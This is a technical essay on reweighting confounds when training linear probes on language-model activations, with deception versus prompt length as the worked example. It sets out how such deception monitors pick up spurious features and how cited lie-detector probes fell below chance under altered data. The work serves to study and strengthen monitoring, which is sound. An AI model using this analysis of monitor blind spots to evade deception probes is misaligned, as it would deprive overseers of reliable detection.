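Rao and colleagues derive their weights from the mismatch between sample and population, assuming that activations with the same label and confound value have the same distribution in both. These are importance weights with deployment as the target, and they match the stabilised weights only if label and confound are independent in deployment. Suppose instead that 60% of deceptive prompts and 40% of honest ones are long in deployment. Each of the two large cells then makes up 30% of prompts instead of 40%, and each of the two small ones 20% instead of 10%, so the weights are 0.75 and 2. The weighted cell counts are 300 and 200, and the mean difference is $u + 0.6v$, which by design keeps a third of the original length component.

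The causal definition of a confounder fits prompts only loosely, since length doesn't make a prompt deceptive. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two other ways a label can become associated with another property. The two can share a cause, as when a role-play scenario makes a prompt both long and deceptive. The association can also come from selection, for example if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. For the role-play prompts, weighting on length is enough if the scenario affects activations only through deception and length. If the scenario also affects them through its style, the weights should be based on scenario type, but there may then be few honest role-play prompts to compare with the deceptive ones.

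### Describing a representation or detecting a concept

Which definition to use depends on what the probe is for. The direction $u$ suits someone who wants to know how a network represents deception, or to change the network's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations. How often deceptive prompts will be long in future data doesn't matter for either purpose. Linn and colleagues recommend weighting when the aim is descriptive, but warn that it may be wrong for a diagnostic test. If a disease is more common in old people, a classifier trained on age-balanced data loses useful information.

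A monitor is like the diagnostic test. In the example, using length gained nine percentage points where the training association held. With the weaker association of 60% and 40%, the best linear probe would use length a little and gain only about one point over reading deception alone. An operator who knows the deployment mix can calculate whether the confound is worth using.

Veitch and colleagues prove a result that helps an operator who doesn't know the mix. They call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if its output doesn't change when the confound changes and everything else stays fixed. When the label causes the features, the best invariant predictor in training is also the best one in any deployment with the same causal relationships and label frequency. A predictor that uses the confound can still do better wherever the association holds. An invariant predictor also discards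 features that the label and the confound both influence, even if they would help in every deployment. Weighting alone doesn't guarantee invariance, because the probe can still use any feature that improves its predictions on the weighted data.

Veitch and colleagues add that calling a dependence spurious is a judgement about the intended use. Using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion, for example, may be reasonable in one application but not in another. The weights are the same whatever $C$ stands for, so they cannot show whether a dependence is spurious.

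### A confound that is part of the concept

Weighting on a covariate that is part of the concept, as insults are part of toxicity, can remove some of the concept itself. Suppose a dataset has 500 toxic comments, 400 of them with insults, and 500 harmless ones, 20 of which contain an insult because someone is joking or quoting. Weighting on insults makes those 20 comments count as 210, and the 400 toxic comments with insults also count as 210. The weighted mean difference then leaves out what insults contribute to toxicity and captures the rest, perhaps threats and contempt, plus whatever distinguishes a real insult from a joking or quoted one.

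For most purposes that is a mistake, because insulting someone is a way of being toxic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the general argument about social categories. A causal diagram treats its variables as separate things that someone could change one at a time. They object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means as a social status, so it doesn't make sense to change the status while holding those effects fixed. One of their examples is a standard analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The gap disappears within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. The usual diagram treats department choice as a separate variable that the analyst can hold fixed, and they dispute the view of sex this assumes.

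The objection is weaker for insulting *words*. A person can use one affectionately or report it in a complaint, so a text can contain an insulting word without being toxic, and a moderator may want a probe that distinguishes the two. A useful check before weighting is whether an example with the concept but without the supposed confound would still be a typical case of the concept. For example, a short lie is still a lie, but it is hard to imagine toxicity without any insult or threat.

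### A confound that the concept causes

Deception might also make answers longer, because a false story needs supporting detail. Length is then a *mediator*, a variable through which the concept acts on the activations. If deception itself raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80% in the same four cells as before, its total effect on the activations is $u + 1.8v$, which equals the unweighted mean difference. Weighting on length removes the $1.8v$ and leaves $u$, the *direct effect*.

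The numbers are identical to those in the original example, where $1.8v$ was an error. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the data arose, because the activations, labels and lengths are the same in both.

Epidemiologists usually want the total effect. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) points out that the coronavirus causes deaths even though its direct effect would look small after controlling for low blood oxygen, lung scarring and blood clots. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) finds relatively few good controls among variables that come after the treatment. But some questions are about direct effects. In *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (2025), Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues consider people of different ages whose brains are scanned at different sites. Age influences where a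 person is scanned, and the scanner influences the measurement, so a researcher studying ageing has to adjust for the site.

Someone studying how a network represents deception is in a similar position. Length has its own direction $v$, and mixing it into the deception direction conflates two things that the network represents separately. For detection, the extra length is evidence of deception as long as lies still make answers longer, which they would not do under an instruction to answer in one sentence.

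### A common effect of the concept and something else

Researchers often keep only prompts that a model answered correctly. Correctness may depend on both the concept and other factors, such as difficulty. Suppose 1,000 questions are split evenly between deceptive and honest wording, and half of each group are hard. The model correctly answers 90% of the easy honest questions, 50% of the hard honest ones, 50% of the easy deceptive ones and 10% of the hard deceptive ones.

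Keeping only the correct ones leaves 350 honest questions, of which 125 (36%) are hard, and 150 deceptive questions, of which 25 (17%) are hard. The filter has created an association between difficulty and deception that did not exist before. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) lists several names for this problem, including selection bias and Berkson's bias. A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect. Weighting on difficulty is the right remedy here because the filter depends only on wording and difficulty, so the remaining questions in each cell are still representative of that cell.

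Weighting on correctness would be a mistake. If all 1,000 questions were kept and weighted to equalise the share of correct answers between the two classes, hard questions would go from half of each class to 60% of the honest class and 40% of the deceptive one, introducing a confound into balanced data. Weighting on a mediator such as answer length can cause the same problem if hard questions also lead to longer answers, because length is then a common effect of deception and difficulty.

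Filtering on correctness doesn't have to unbalance the classes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They dropped questions that the assistant got wrong, which limited the data to facts the models knew. Each question supplied one true and one false answer, so dropping it removed both, and the two classes still covered the same questions.

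### One text, two properties

A prompt's length and its deceptiveness are both properties of the same words, whereas a patient's age and treatment are separate facts. If the covariates included the entire text, they would determine the label, and every propensity score would be 0 or 1. The score is useful only when the covariates are a summary of the text, such as its length or topic, that does not determine the label.

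Changing a document's label requires changing its words, which may change other attributes too. Neubrander and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect of the label from the effect of the property itself. The effect of the label is the difference between documents with and without the property, including everything else that tends to differ between them, while the effect of the property is the difference when the other attributes are held fixed. An unweighted mean difference estimates the effect of the label. Weighting moves the estimate towards the effect of the property, but adjusts only for the attributes in $C$.

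Networks have one advantage over patients, because they can process both versions of a text. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs of sentences, identical except for the word carrying the concept, and to subtract the mean activations. This suits gender, where "he" can replace "she", but deception seldom depends on a single word. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also warns that rewritten texts can introduce new spurious correlations.

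Even a prompt's length is hard to change without changing something else. *Rift* (2026) measures how many directions a prompt's activations spread across, and finds that the number is higher for prompts that tell a model to lie. Those prompts were also longer, so *Rift* padded the honest ones with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. The ratio between the two groups' scores fell from 1.49 to 1.33, and the measure still separated all 20 pairs. *Rift* concludes that the gap is about deception. Length alone doesn't explain it, but only the honest prompts had padding and only the lying ones had role-play instructions, so the texts still differed in more than deception.

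von Klinski and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. In their original data, true answers always followed the assistant's instructions and false ones always followed a persona's, so the instructions alone revealed the label. They then placed both answers after the persona's instructions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe that works by asking the model whether it lied fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than chance. But the true answers now disobeyed the persona's instructions and were less likely under the model. In a separate test in which the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. Holding the instructions fixed had made truth go together with disobedience. "Changing only the concept" therefore needs a list of what stays fixed. Weights can balance what is on the list, but anything else that accompanies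 deception among prompts of the same length remains in the learned direction.

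## What direction a weighted probe learns

Weighting makes deception and length independent in the training sample. It does not guarantee that the probe's direction equals the concept direction $u$, or that the probe's score stays the same when a prompt gets longer but no more deceptive. A probe can have either property without the other. To isolate the effect of the weights, we assume that length is the only confound, that all four cells contain prompts, and that there are enough prompts for sampling error to be negligible.

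### Orthogonal concept and confound directions

In the example with 1,000 prompts, $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, and the weighted mean difference is exactly $u$. Linear discriminant analysis takes one more step. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar{x}_{Z=1} - \bar{x}_{Z=0}\right).$$

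This shrinks the mean difference in directions where activations vary a lot within each class.

Before weighting, 80% of one class and 20% of the other are long, so $C$ has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ within each class. Length moves activations by 3, which adds $3^2 \times 0.16 = 1.44$ to the noise variance of 1 along $v$. The mean difference of $u + 1.8v$ therefore becomes

$$w = u + \frac{1.8}{2.44}\,v \approx u + 0.74v.$$

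Its cosine with $u$ is 0.80, compared with 0.49 for the unweighted mean difference. The discriminant reduces the confound even without weights, because length also varies within each class and so counts partly as noise.

After weighting, half of each class is long. The mean difference is $u$, and the variance along $v$ rises to $1 + 9 \times 0.25 = 3.25$. Since $u$ has no component along $v$, the larger variance does not affect $w$, and $w = u$.

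Logistic regression and support vector machines multiply each prompt's loss by its weight. Here they also learn the direction of $u$. In the weighted sample, an activation's component along $v$ depends only on length and noise, both unrelated to deception, so including it would only make the score noisier.

### Overlapping directions

Concept and confound directions need not be orthogonal. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than this by using approximately orthogonal directions. In ResNet50, their probes for *sink* and *toilet* had a cosine similarity of 0.44, though some of this similarity may arise because the two objects appear in the same rooms. Palit and colleagues report cosine similarities of at most 0.069 between four concept directions in a language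 model, but they had orthogonalised the directions first.

Suppose that $u$ and $v$ have a dot product of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) and the rest of the example stays the same. The weighted mean difference is still $u$, but making a prompt long now raises its score by $u \cdot 3v = 1.5$, while making it deceptive raises it by $u \cdot u = 1$. Long honest prompts average 1.5 and short deceptive ones 1.0. The score depends more on length than on deception, even though the sample is balanced and the direction is correct.

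For the discriminant, the weighted covariance matrix is $\Sigma = I + 2.25\,vv^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Its inverse is $I - \frac{2.25}{3.25}\,vv^\top$, so

$$w = u - \frac{2.25}{3.25}\,(v \cdot u)\,v \approx u - 0.35v.$$

This direction is much less sensitive to length than $u$. Changing the length moves the score by $3(0.5 - 0.346) \approx 0.46$, and changing the concept moves it by $1 - 0.5 \times 0.346 \approx 0.83$. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that logistic regression finds the same direction as the discriminant when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. Here each class has two clusters, one for each length, but the two methods still nearly agree.

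The table compares the probes when $u \cdot v = 0.5$. The large cells are the long deceptive and short honest prompts, and the small cells are the short deceptive and long honest ones. Each probe's threshold is halfway between its average training scores for the two classes, and the noise is Gaussian.

| Probe | Direction | Score change, concept | Score change, length | Accuracy, large cells | Accuracy, small cells |
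|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, unweighted | $u + 1.8v$ | 1.90 | 6.90 | 96% | 15% |
| Discriminant, unweighted | $u + 0.44v$ | 1.22 | 2.83 | 94% | 27% |
| Mean difference, weighted | $u$ | 1.00 | 1.50 | 89% | 40% |
| Discriminant, weighted | $u - 0.35v$ | 0.83 | 0.46 | 77% | 58% |
| Insensitive to length | $u - 0.5v$ | 0.75 | 0 | 67% | 67% |

None of the four fitted probes learns the direction in the last row, which subtracts enough of $v$ to cancel the effect of length. The weighted discriminant subtracts less of $v$ because $u$ points partly along $v$, so subtracting $v$ also removes some of the concept. The discriminant maximises the squared score change from the concept divided by the score's variance within a class. This ratio is 0.64 for $u$, 0.83 for $u - 0.35v$ and 0.75 for $u - 0.5v$. With four equal cells, their accuracies are 64.8%, 67.5% and 66.8%, so the best classifier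 on the weighted sample keeps some sensitivity to length.

The discriminant corrects more thoroughly for a stronger confound. If length moved activations by 10 instead of 3, the discriminant would subtract $0.48v$, and length would change the score by only 0.19. The remaining sensitivity is largest, at 0.5, for a confound of strength 2, because weaker confounds move activations less and stronger ones are removed more fully.

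### Patterns and filters

The two weighted probes learn different directions because they estimate different quantities. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a *pattern*, which describes how a signal appears in the measurements, from a *filter*, which best extracts the signal from them. In one of their examples, the first channel of a brain recording contains a signal plus the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is $(1, 0)$, but the best filter is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the heartbeat.

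A mean-difference probe estimates a pattern, while a discriminative probe is a filter. In the example with overlapping directions, the filter $u - 0.35v$ subtracts part of the activation's component along $v$, which serves as a rough measurement of length.

A filter can give a large weight to a channel that contains no signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different means in one channel and the same mean in a second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best filter gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the score's correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92.

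They also prove that a filter can be turned back into a pattern. For a single score, the pattern is proportional to

$$a = \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same formula to support vector machines, to find which connections between brain regions reflect a task. For a weighted probe, $\Sigma_x$ has to use the weights too. The weighted covariance turns $u - 0.35v$ back into $u$, but the unweighted one turns it into a multiple of $u + 0.29v$, which brings part of the confound back.

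Weighting is still needed to remove the association with a measured confound, because the conversion only removes a filter's adjustments for everything else. Applied to the unweighted discriminant, the conversion returns the unweighted mean difference, $u + 1.8v$. Haufe and colleagues warn that neither patterns nor filters separate brain processes that are correlated with each other, and that analysing the data cannot show whether such a correlation comes from the brain's organisation or from a badly designed experiment.

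Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern, in which a distractor six times as strong as the signal varied independently of it. Weighting tries to create the same independence between the concept and the confound. Three versions of logistic regression produced filters whose correlations with the true pattern were between 0.44 and 0.76, while patterns derived from the same filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

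Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in image-recognition networks. They edited images to add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp, and took the resulting change in activations as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to this direction than a support vector machine's weights were, but the support vector machine separated the classes better.

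Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks to stop relying on timestamps, using each probe's direction to specify what to unlearn. Before retraining, the timestamp accounted for 62% of what VGG16 relied on, by their measure. That share fell to 26% with the mean difference, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of classifier. In two other networks, no method lowered the share by more than three percentage points, so a better direction did not always produce a better correction. They recommend classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present.

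Experiments on language models gave similar results. *The Geometry of Truth* describes adding a probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B so that the model would label false statements as true. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the model was as confident as it is for a true statement. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. A pattern's advantage for changing behaviour therefore varies a lot between models, but the mean difference scored higher in seven of the eight conditions tested.

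### Why a balanced sample can still give a length-sensitive score

A probe fitted to the weighted sample can still respond to length, even when length no longer predicts deception in that sample. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. With stabilised weights for a label $y$ and a confound $z$, the best predictor on the weighted data ignores features that depend only on $z$, but it can still use features that mix $z$ with $y$.

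In an example from Puli and colleagues, one feature is $y - z$ plus noise and the other is $y + z$ plus a smaller amount of noise. Both features help to predict $y$, so a predictor trained on balanced data uses both. It gives more weight to the less noisy one, so the confound $z$ doesn't cancel. If $z$ later takes values around $-2y$, the feature $y + z$ falls as the label rises, the opposite of what the predictor learned. Puli and colleagues show that the predictor can then do worse than one that ignores the features. The unweighted sum of the two features avoids this problem because $z$ cancels, leaving $2y$ plus noise.

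Puli and colleagues address this by requiring that, in the weighted data, the confound be independent of the label given the probe's output. The weighted mean difference fails this test when $u$ and $v$ overlap. At its threshold score of 1.25, a short prompt has a 68% chance of being deceptive and a long one 32%. The direction $u - 0.5v$ passes. They prove that predictors that meet the requirement never do worse than a predictor that ignores the input, whatever the association between confound and label in deployment.

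A direction that fails the test can lose accuracy when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose deployment reverses the training association, so that 20% of deceptive prompts and 80% of honest ones are long. When the directions overlap, the weighted mean difference then classifies 50% of prompts correctly, no better than guessing. The weighted discriminant classifies 62% correctly, and $u - 0.5v$ stays at 67%.

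A weighted mean-difference probe is insensitive to the confound only if $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal. The weighted discriminant has a different condition,

$$u^\top N^{-1} v = 0,$$

where $N$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The two conditions coincide if the noise has the same variance in every direction, as in the examples so far. Otherwise they can conflict. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal but the noise along them has a correlation of 0.5. The weighted mean difference is $u$, and length has no effect on its score. The weighted discriminant is proportional to $u - 0.15v$, because the component along $v$ helps it to predict and subtract the noise along $u$. Subtracting that component also subtracts some of the effect of length, so long prompts now score 0.46 lower than short ones, against a score change of 1 for deception. Neither probe is the safer choice in general, and a user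 has to measure the sensitivity.

### Measuring confound sensitivity

To measure confound sensitivity, compare the average scores in two cells with the same concept label:

$$S_z = E[\,w \cdot x \mid Z = z, C = 1\,] - E[\,w \cdot x \mid Z = z, C = 0\,].$$

$S_1$ compares long deceptive prompts with short deceptive ones, and $S_0$ does the same for honest prompts. The averages should come from prompts the probe did not train on, and they need no weights because each one uses prompts from a single cell. Comparing all long prompts with all short ones would be a mistake, because more of the long ones are deceptive. For the weighted mean difference with overlapping directions, it would give 2.1 instead of 1.5.

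Doubling $w$ doubles every score difference without changing any classification. Dividing $S_z$ by the score change from the concept removes this dependence on scale. The ratio is 1.5 for the weighted mean difference and 0.56 for the weighted discriminant.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related but stricter definition. It calls a concept vector *entangled* with a second concept if every activation with the second concept scores higher than every activation without it. Noise can keep a vector from meeting this definition even when the second concept strongly affects its scores. The unweighted mean difference in the original example has a sensitivity of 5.4, but it would not count as entangled because about 3% of long prompts would still score below a randomly chosen short prompt with the same label. The definition also doesn't hold the first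 concept fixed, so an association between the two concepts in the test data can affect the result.

Accuracy in each cell shows how the sensitivity affects a monitor with a fixed threshold. Average accuracy can hide this effect even on a balanced test set. The weighted mean difference averages 65% accuracy over four equal cells, close to the insensitive direction's 67%, but it catches only 40% of short deceptive prompts. Estimates for small cells are imprecise. Holding out a fifth of the 1,000 prompts leaves 20 short deceptive ones, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that error to 2.5 points would take about 400 prompts in that cell alone.

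Measuring AUROC separately for short and long prompts does not reveal the problem. The weighted mean difference has an AUROC of 0.76 in both groups, because length raises the scores of deceptive and honest prompts equally and so doesn't change their order within each group. Giving each group its own threshold corrects for this shift. With a threshold of 0.5 for short prompts and 2.0 for long ones, the same probe reaches 69% accuracy in every cell, better than the insensitive direction with a single threshold. This requires measuring the confound in deployment, which is easy for length but harder for something like writing style.

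### When the confound changes the concept's effect

The examples so far assume that deception moves short and long prompts in the same way. If it doesn't, the concept and the confound *interact*. Suppose that deception moves the activations of short prompts by $u_0$ and those of long prompts by $u_1$. The weighted mean difference is then

$$P(C=0)\,u_0 + P(C=1)\,u_1,$$

an average over the lengths in the training set. With half of the prompts long, it is $0.5u_0 + 0.5u_1$. The unweighted mean difference is $0.2u_0 + 0.8u_1 + 1.8v$, which contains the confound and also represents mainly long prompts, because most deceptive prompts are long.

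The weights determine how the effect is averaged. Entropy balancing in its original form, which reweights only the honest prompts, removes the $1.8v$ term but leaves $0.2u_0 + 0.8u_1$, the average effect for the deceptive prompts. Without an interaction, both kinds of weights give the same direction.

Linn and colleagues simulate a brain disease whose effect interacts with age. The disease changes the volume of one brain region by $-0.5 - 4A$, where $A$ is age scaled from 0 to 1. The effect ranges from $-0.5$ for the youngest people to $-4.5$ for the oldest, with an average of $-2.5$ over all ages. In a sample where older people are more often ill, the raw difference between people with and without the disease is about $-4.8$. Correct weights recover the average of $-2.5$, which overstates the effect in the youngest people and understates it in the oldest.

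*The Geometry of Truth* examines true and false statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", along with versions containing "not". In one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements is almost orthogonal to the one for negated statements. If negation is the confound and the two directions have equal length, their average has a cosine of only about 0.71 with each. In the same model, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers are nearly opposite, so their average could be close to zero.

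An average of this kind can still be useful. The paper suggests that the model may represent both truth, $t$, and close association between two things such as Beijing and China, $a$. True statements without negation tend to contain closely associated names, but true negated statements tend not to. The directions for the two kinds of statement would then be $t + a$ and $t - a$, which average to $t$. These directions are orthogonal if $t$ and $a$ are equally long, and nearly opposite if $a$ is much longer.

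The intervention results are fairly consistent with this explanation. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the mean difference's effect on LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, which the paper calls surprising. Cancellation may explain the drop, because the combination made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.66) in LLaMA-2-70B, where both kinds of statement separate along a common direction.

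Confound sensitivity can miss an interaction. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are orthogonal and have equal norms, the weighted mean difference is equally sensitive to length for deceptive and honest prompts. Deception then changes its score by the same amount at both lengths, but only half as much as it changes the score of a probe built for one length. Comparing directions estimated separately from short and long prompts is also unreliable without a lot of data. With 4,000-dimensional activations and unit noise in every direction, two estimates of the *same* unit vector, each made from cells of 100 and 400 prompts, have a cosine of only about 0.02.

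A more reliable test is to fit the direction on short prompts, then measure how much deception changes the score on held-out short prompts and on long prompts. If the changes are similar, one direction can serve both lengths. If deception barely changes the scores of long prompts, separate probes for each length will detect it better than an averaged direction, even though each trains on only half the prompts.

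## Why weights can have no effect on separable activations

The weighted probes described so far had enough prompts to make sampling error negligible. Most probe datasets are much smaller, with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and thousands of numbers in each activation, so a linear classifier can usually label every training prompt correctly. Weights change a fit by making some errors count more than others. If the classifier makes no errors, the weights may have no effect, depending on the fitting method.

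### More dimensions than prompts

Training data is *separable* if some linear classifier labels it without error. With 1,000 prompts and 5,120-dimensional activations (the width of LLaMA-2-13B), a direction $w$ that scores every deceptive prompt at exactly 1 and every honest one at exactly −1 has to satisfy 1,000 equations in 5,120 unknowns. A solution exists whenever no activation is a linear combination of the others, which noise practically guarantees. This holds for any labels, even ones assigned by coin flip, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the activations represent the concept.

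Linn and colleagues note that data with more features than observations are almost always separable, and a single brain scan can have over a million features. Data can also be separable when there are more prompts than dimensions. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) consider classes that form Gaussian clouds. In large samples, such data become separable once the ratio of dimensions to examples passes a threshold, which is never higher than one half. With 5,120 dimensions, they would be separable even with about 10,000 examples. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 examples, training error reached zero at about 45 features.

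### What a weight does in a support vector machine

Write $y_i = 1$ for a deceptive prompt and $y_i = -1$ for an honest one. A *hard-margin* support vector machine solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The left side of the constraint is the prompt's *margin*, which is positive if the probe labels the prompt correctly. The smallest $w$ that meets the constraints gives the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

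This problem has no sum of losses, so there is nothing for a weight to multiply. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain the consequence in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* by treating a weight of 4 as four copies of the same example. The three extra copies only repeat the first copy's constraint, so the solution stays the same.

A *soft-margin* machine allows some prompts to fall short of a margin of 1 and charges for the shortfall $\xi_i$. With example weights $\omega_i$, it minimises $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \kappa\sum_i \omega_i\,\xi_i$, where $\kappa$ sets the overall price. The solution has the form

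$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \kappa\,\omega_i.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ measures how much one prompt influences the direction, and the weight only caps that influence. A cap has no effect if $\alpha_i$ would stay below it anyway. If $\kappa$ is large enough, no cap binds and the result is the hard-margin solution. If $\kappa$ is very small, every $\alpha_i$ reaches its cap, and the direction is $\kappa\sum_i \omega_i y_i x_i$, which is a multiple of the weighted mean difference when both classes have the same total weight.

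### Why logistic regression ends up in the same place

Logistic regression minimizes a sum of losses, and the weights multiply the terms of that sum. But on separable data, the loss has no minimum unless something limits the size of $w$. Once $w$ labels every prompt correctly, doubling it makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so $w$ grows without bound and only its direction can converge.

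Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out which direction that is. Gradient descent repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On any separable dataset, from any starting point and with small enough steps, $w$ after $t$ steps is

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the hard-margin solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. Dividing by the length of $w(t)$ leaves the direction of $\hat{w}$ in the limit. Their result is for a probe without an intercept. Adding one as an extra constant feature gives a slightly different solution, which also keeps the intercept small.

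The shape of the loss explains this result. A correctly labelled prompt with a large margin $m$ has a logistic loss of about $e^{-m}$. As $w$ grows, the prompts with the smallest margins come to dominate the total, and these are the prompts that determine the hard-margin solution. A weight changes the loss to

$$\omega\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log \omega)},$$

so it has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5. The margins grow without limit, and eventually a difference of 5.5 no longer matters.

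The probe's direction can take a very long time to approach its limit. The smallest margin grows roughly as $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and $\log t$ is only about 14 after a million steps. The direction's distance from its limit shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, as $1/t$, and can look negligible long before the direction has settled.

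Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the result to weighted losses. They prove that the direction converges to the same limit for any positive, bounded weights, with a distance of at most about

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \omega) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ bounds the weights, $\gamma^*$ is the widest achievable margin and $p^*$ lists the influences $\alpha_i$ in the hard-margin solution, scaled to add up to 1. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights, scaled in the same way, differ from these influences. Weights therefore change how fast the probe converges, but not the solution it converges to. If only part of the data is separable, weights still affect the fit to the rest, where the loss has a finite minimum that depends on the weights.

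Slow convergence doesn't reliably preserve the weights' effect on a probe. Common software fits logistic regression with an *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|^2$ to the loss, and uses algorithms that can find the minimum far faster than plain gradient descent. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of the minimising $w$ also approaches the hard-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues add that some training methods, such as the optimiser Adam, can lead to a different limit.

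### Weights of up to 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the theory applies to whole neural networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, using 17 class weightings from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on the share of test images that the classifiers labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this share was no longer clearly related to the weights.

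On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because each prediction in that group was a majority vote over nine training runs. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the weights' effect, because the network could still fit every label.

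The effect of weighting was also slow to disappear in a language model. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task for which people usually stop after three or four passes through the data. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to stabilise. Someone who stops after the usual number of passes may therefore see a weighting effect that depends on when they stopped.

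These experiments weighted whole classes, which mostly affects where the boundary between cats and dogs lies. Weights meant to correct for a confound have to change the probe's direction, and a worked example shows how little they can change it.

### The example in 5,120 dimensions

Suppose the activations for the 1,000 prompts again follow $x = Zu + 3Cv + \text{noise}$, but now have 5,120 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1 in each. The vectors $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, and the cells still contain 400, 100, 100 and 400 prompts.

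The squared length of each prompt's noise vector $\varepsilon_i$ is about 5,120. Two such vectors have a typical dot product of about 72, a cosine of 0.014. The calculation approximates the noise vectors as orthogonal to each other and to $u$ and $v$.

The probe can then adjust each training prompt's score separately. Adding $\beta_i\varepsilon_i$ to $w$ moves the score of prompt $i$ by $5{,}120\,\beta_i$ and leaves the other 999 scores alone. Write the whole direction as $w = a\,u + c\,v + \sum_i \beta_i\varepsilon_i$ and require every prompt to have a margin of exactly 1. The noise terms have to supply whatever the $u$ and $v$ parts leave missing:

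$$r_i = y_i - b - a\,Z_i - 3c\,C_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{r_i}{5{,}120}.$$

Each adjustment adds $r_i^2/5{,}120$ to the squared norm, so the smallest $w$ minimises

$$a^2 + c^2 + \frac{1}{5{,}120}\sum_i r_i^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero and eliminating $b$ gives two equations:

$$5{,}370\,a + 450\,c = 500, \qquad 450\,a + 7{,}370\,c = 900.$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.083$ and $c \approx 0.117$, so the signal part of the direction is proportional to $u + 1.4v$. The weights do not enter the calculation, so stabilised weights, weights of 256 to 1 and no weights all give the same probe.

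This is also the hard-margin solution, because every prompt's noise adjustment pushes its score towards the correct label, so every prompt's constraint is binding. The missing amount $r_i$ has magnitude 0.78 for prompts in large cells and 1.13 for those in small cells. Each prompt in a small cell therefore has 1.45 times the influence of one in a large cell, but balancing the cells would require a ratio of 4. The influences $\alpha_i$ are about 0.00015 in large cells and 0.00022 in small ones. In a soft-margin machine with $\kappa = 1$, a common default, the stabilised weights would cap them at 0.625 and 2.5 respectively. These caps are thousands of times larger than the influences, so they have no effect.

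The probe labels all its training prompts correctly. On new prompts, it is right about 70% of the time in the large cells and 37% in the small ones. Most of its direction is noise from the training prompts, which does not help it label new ones.

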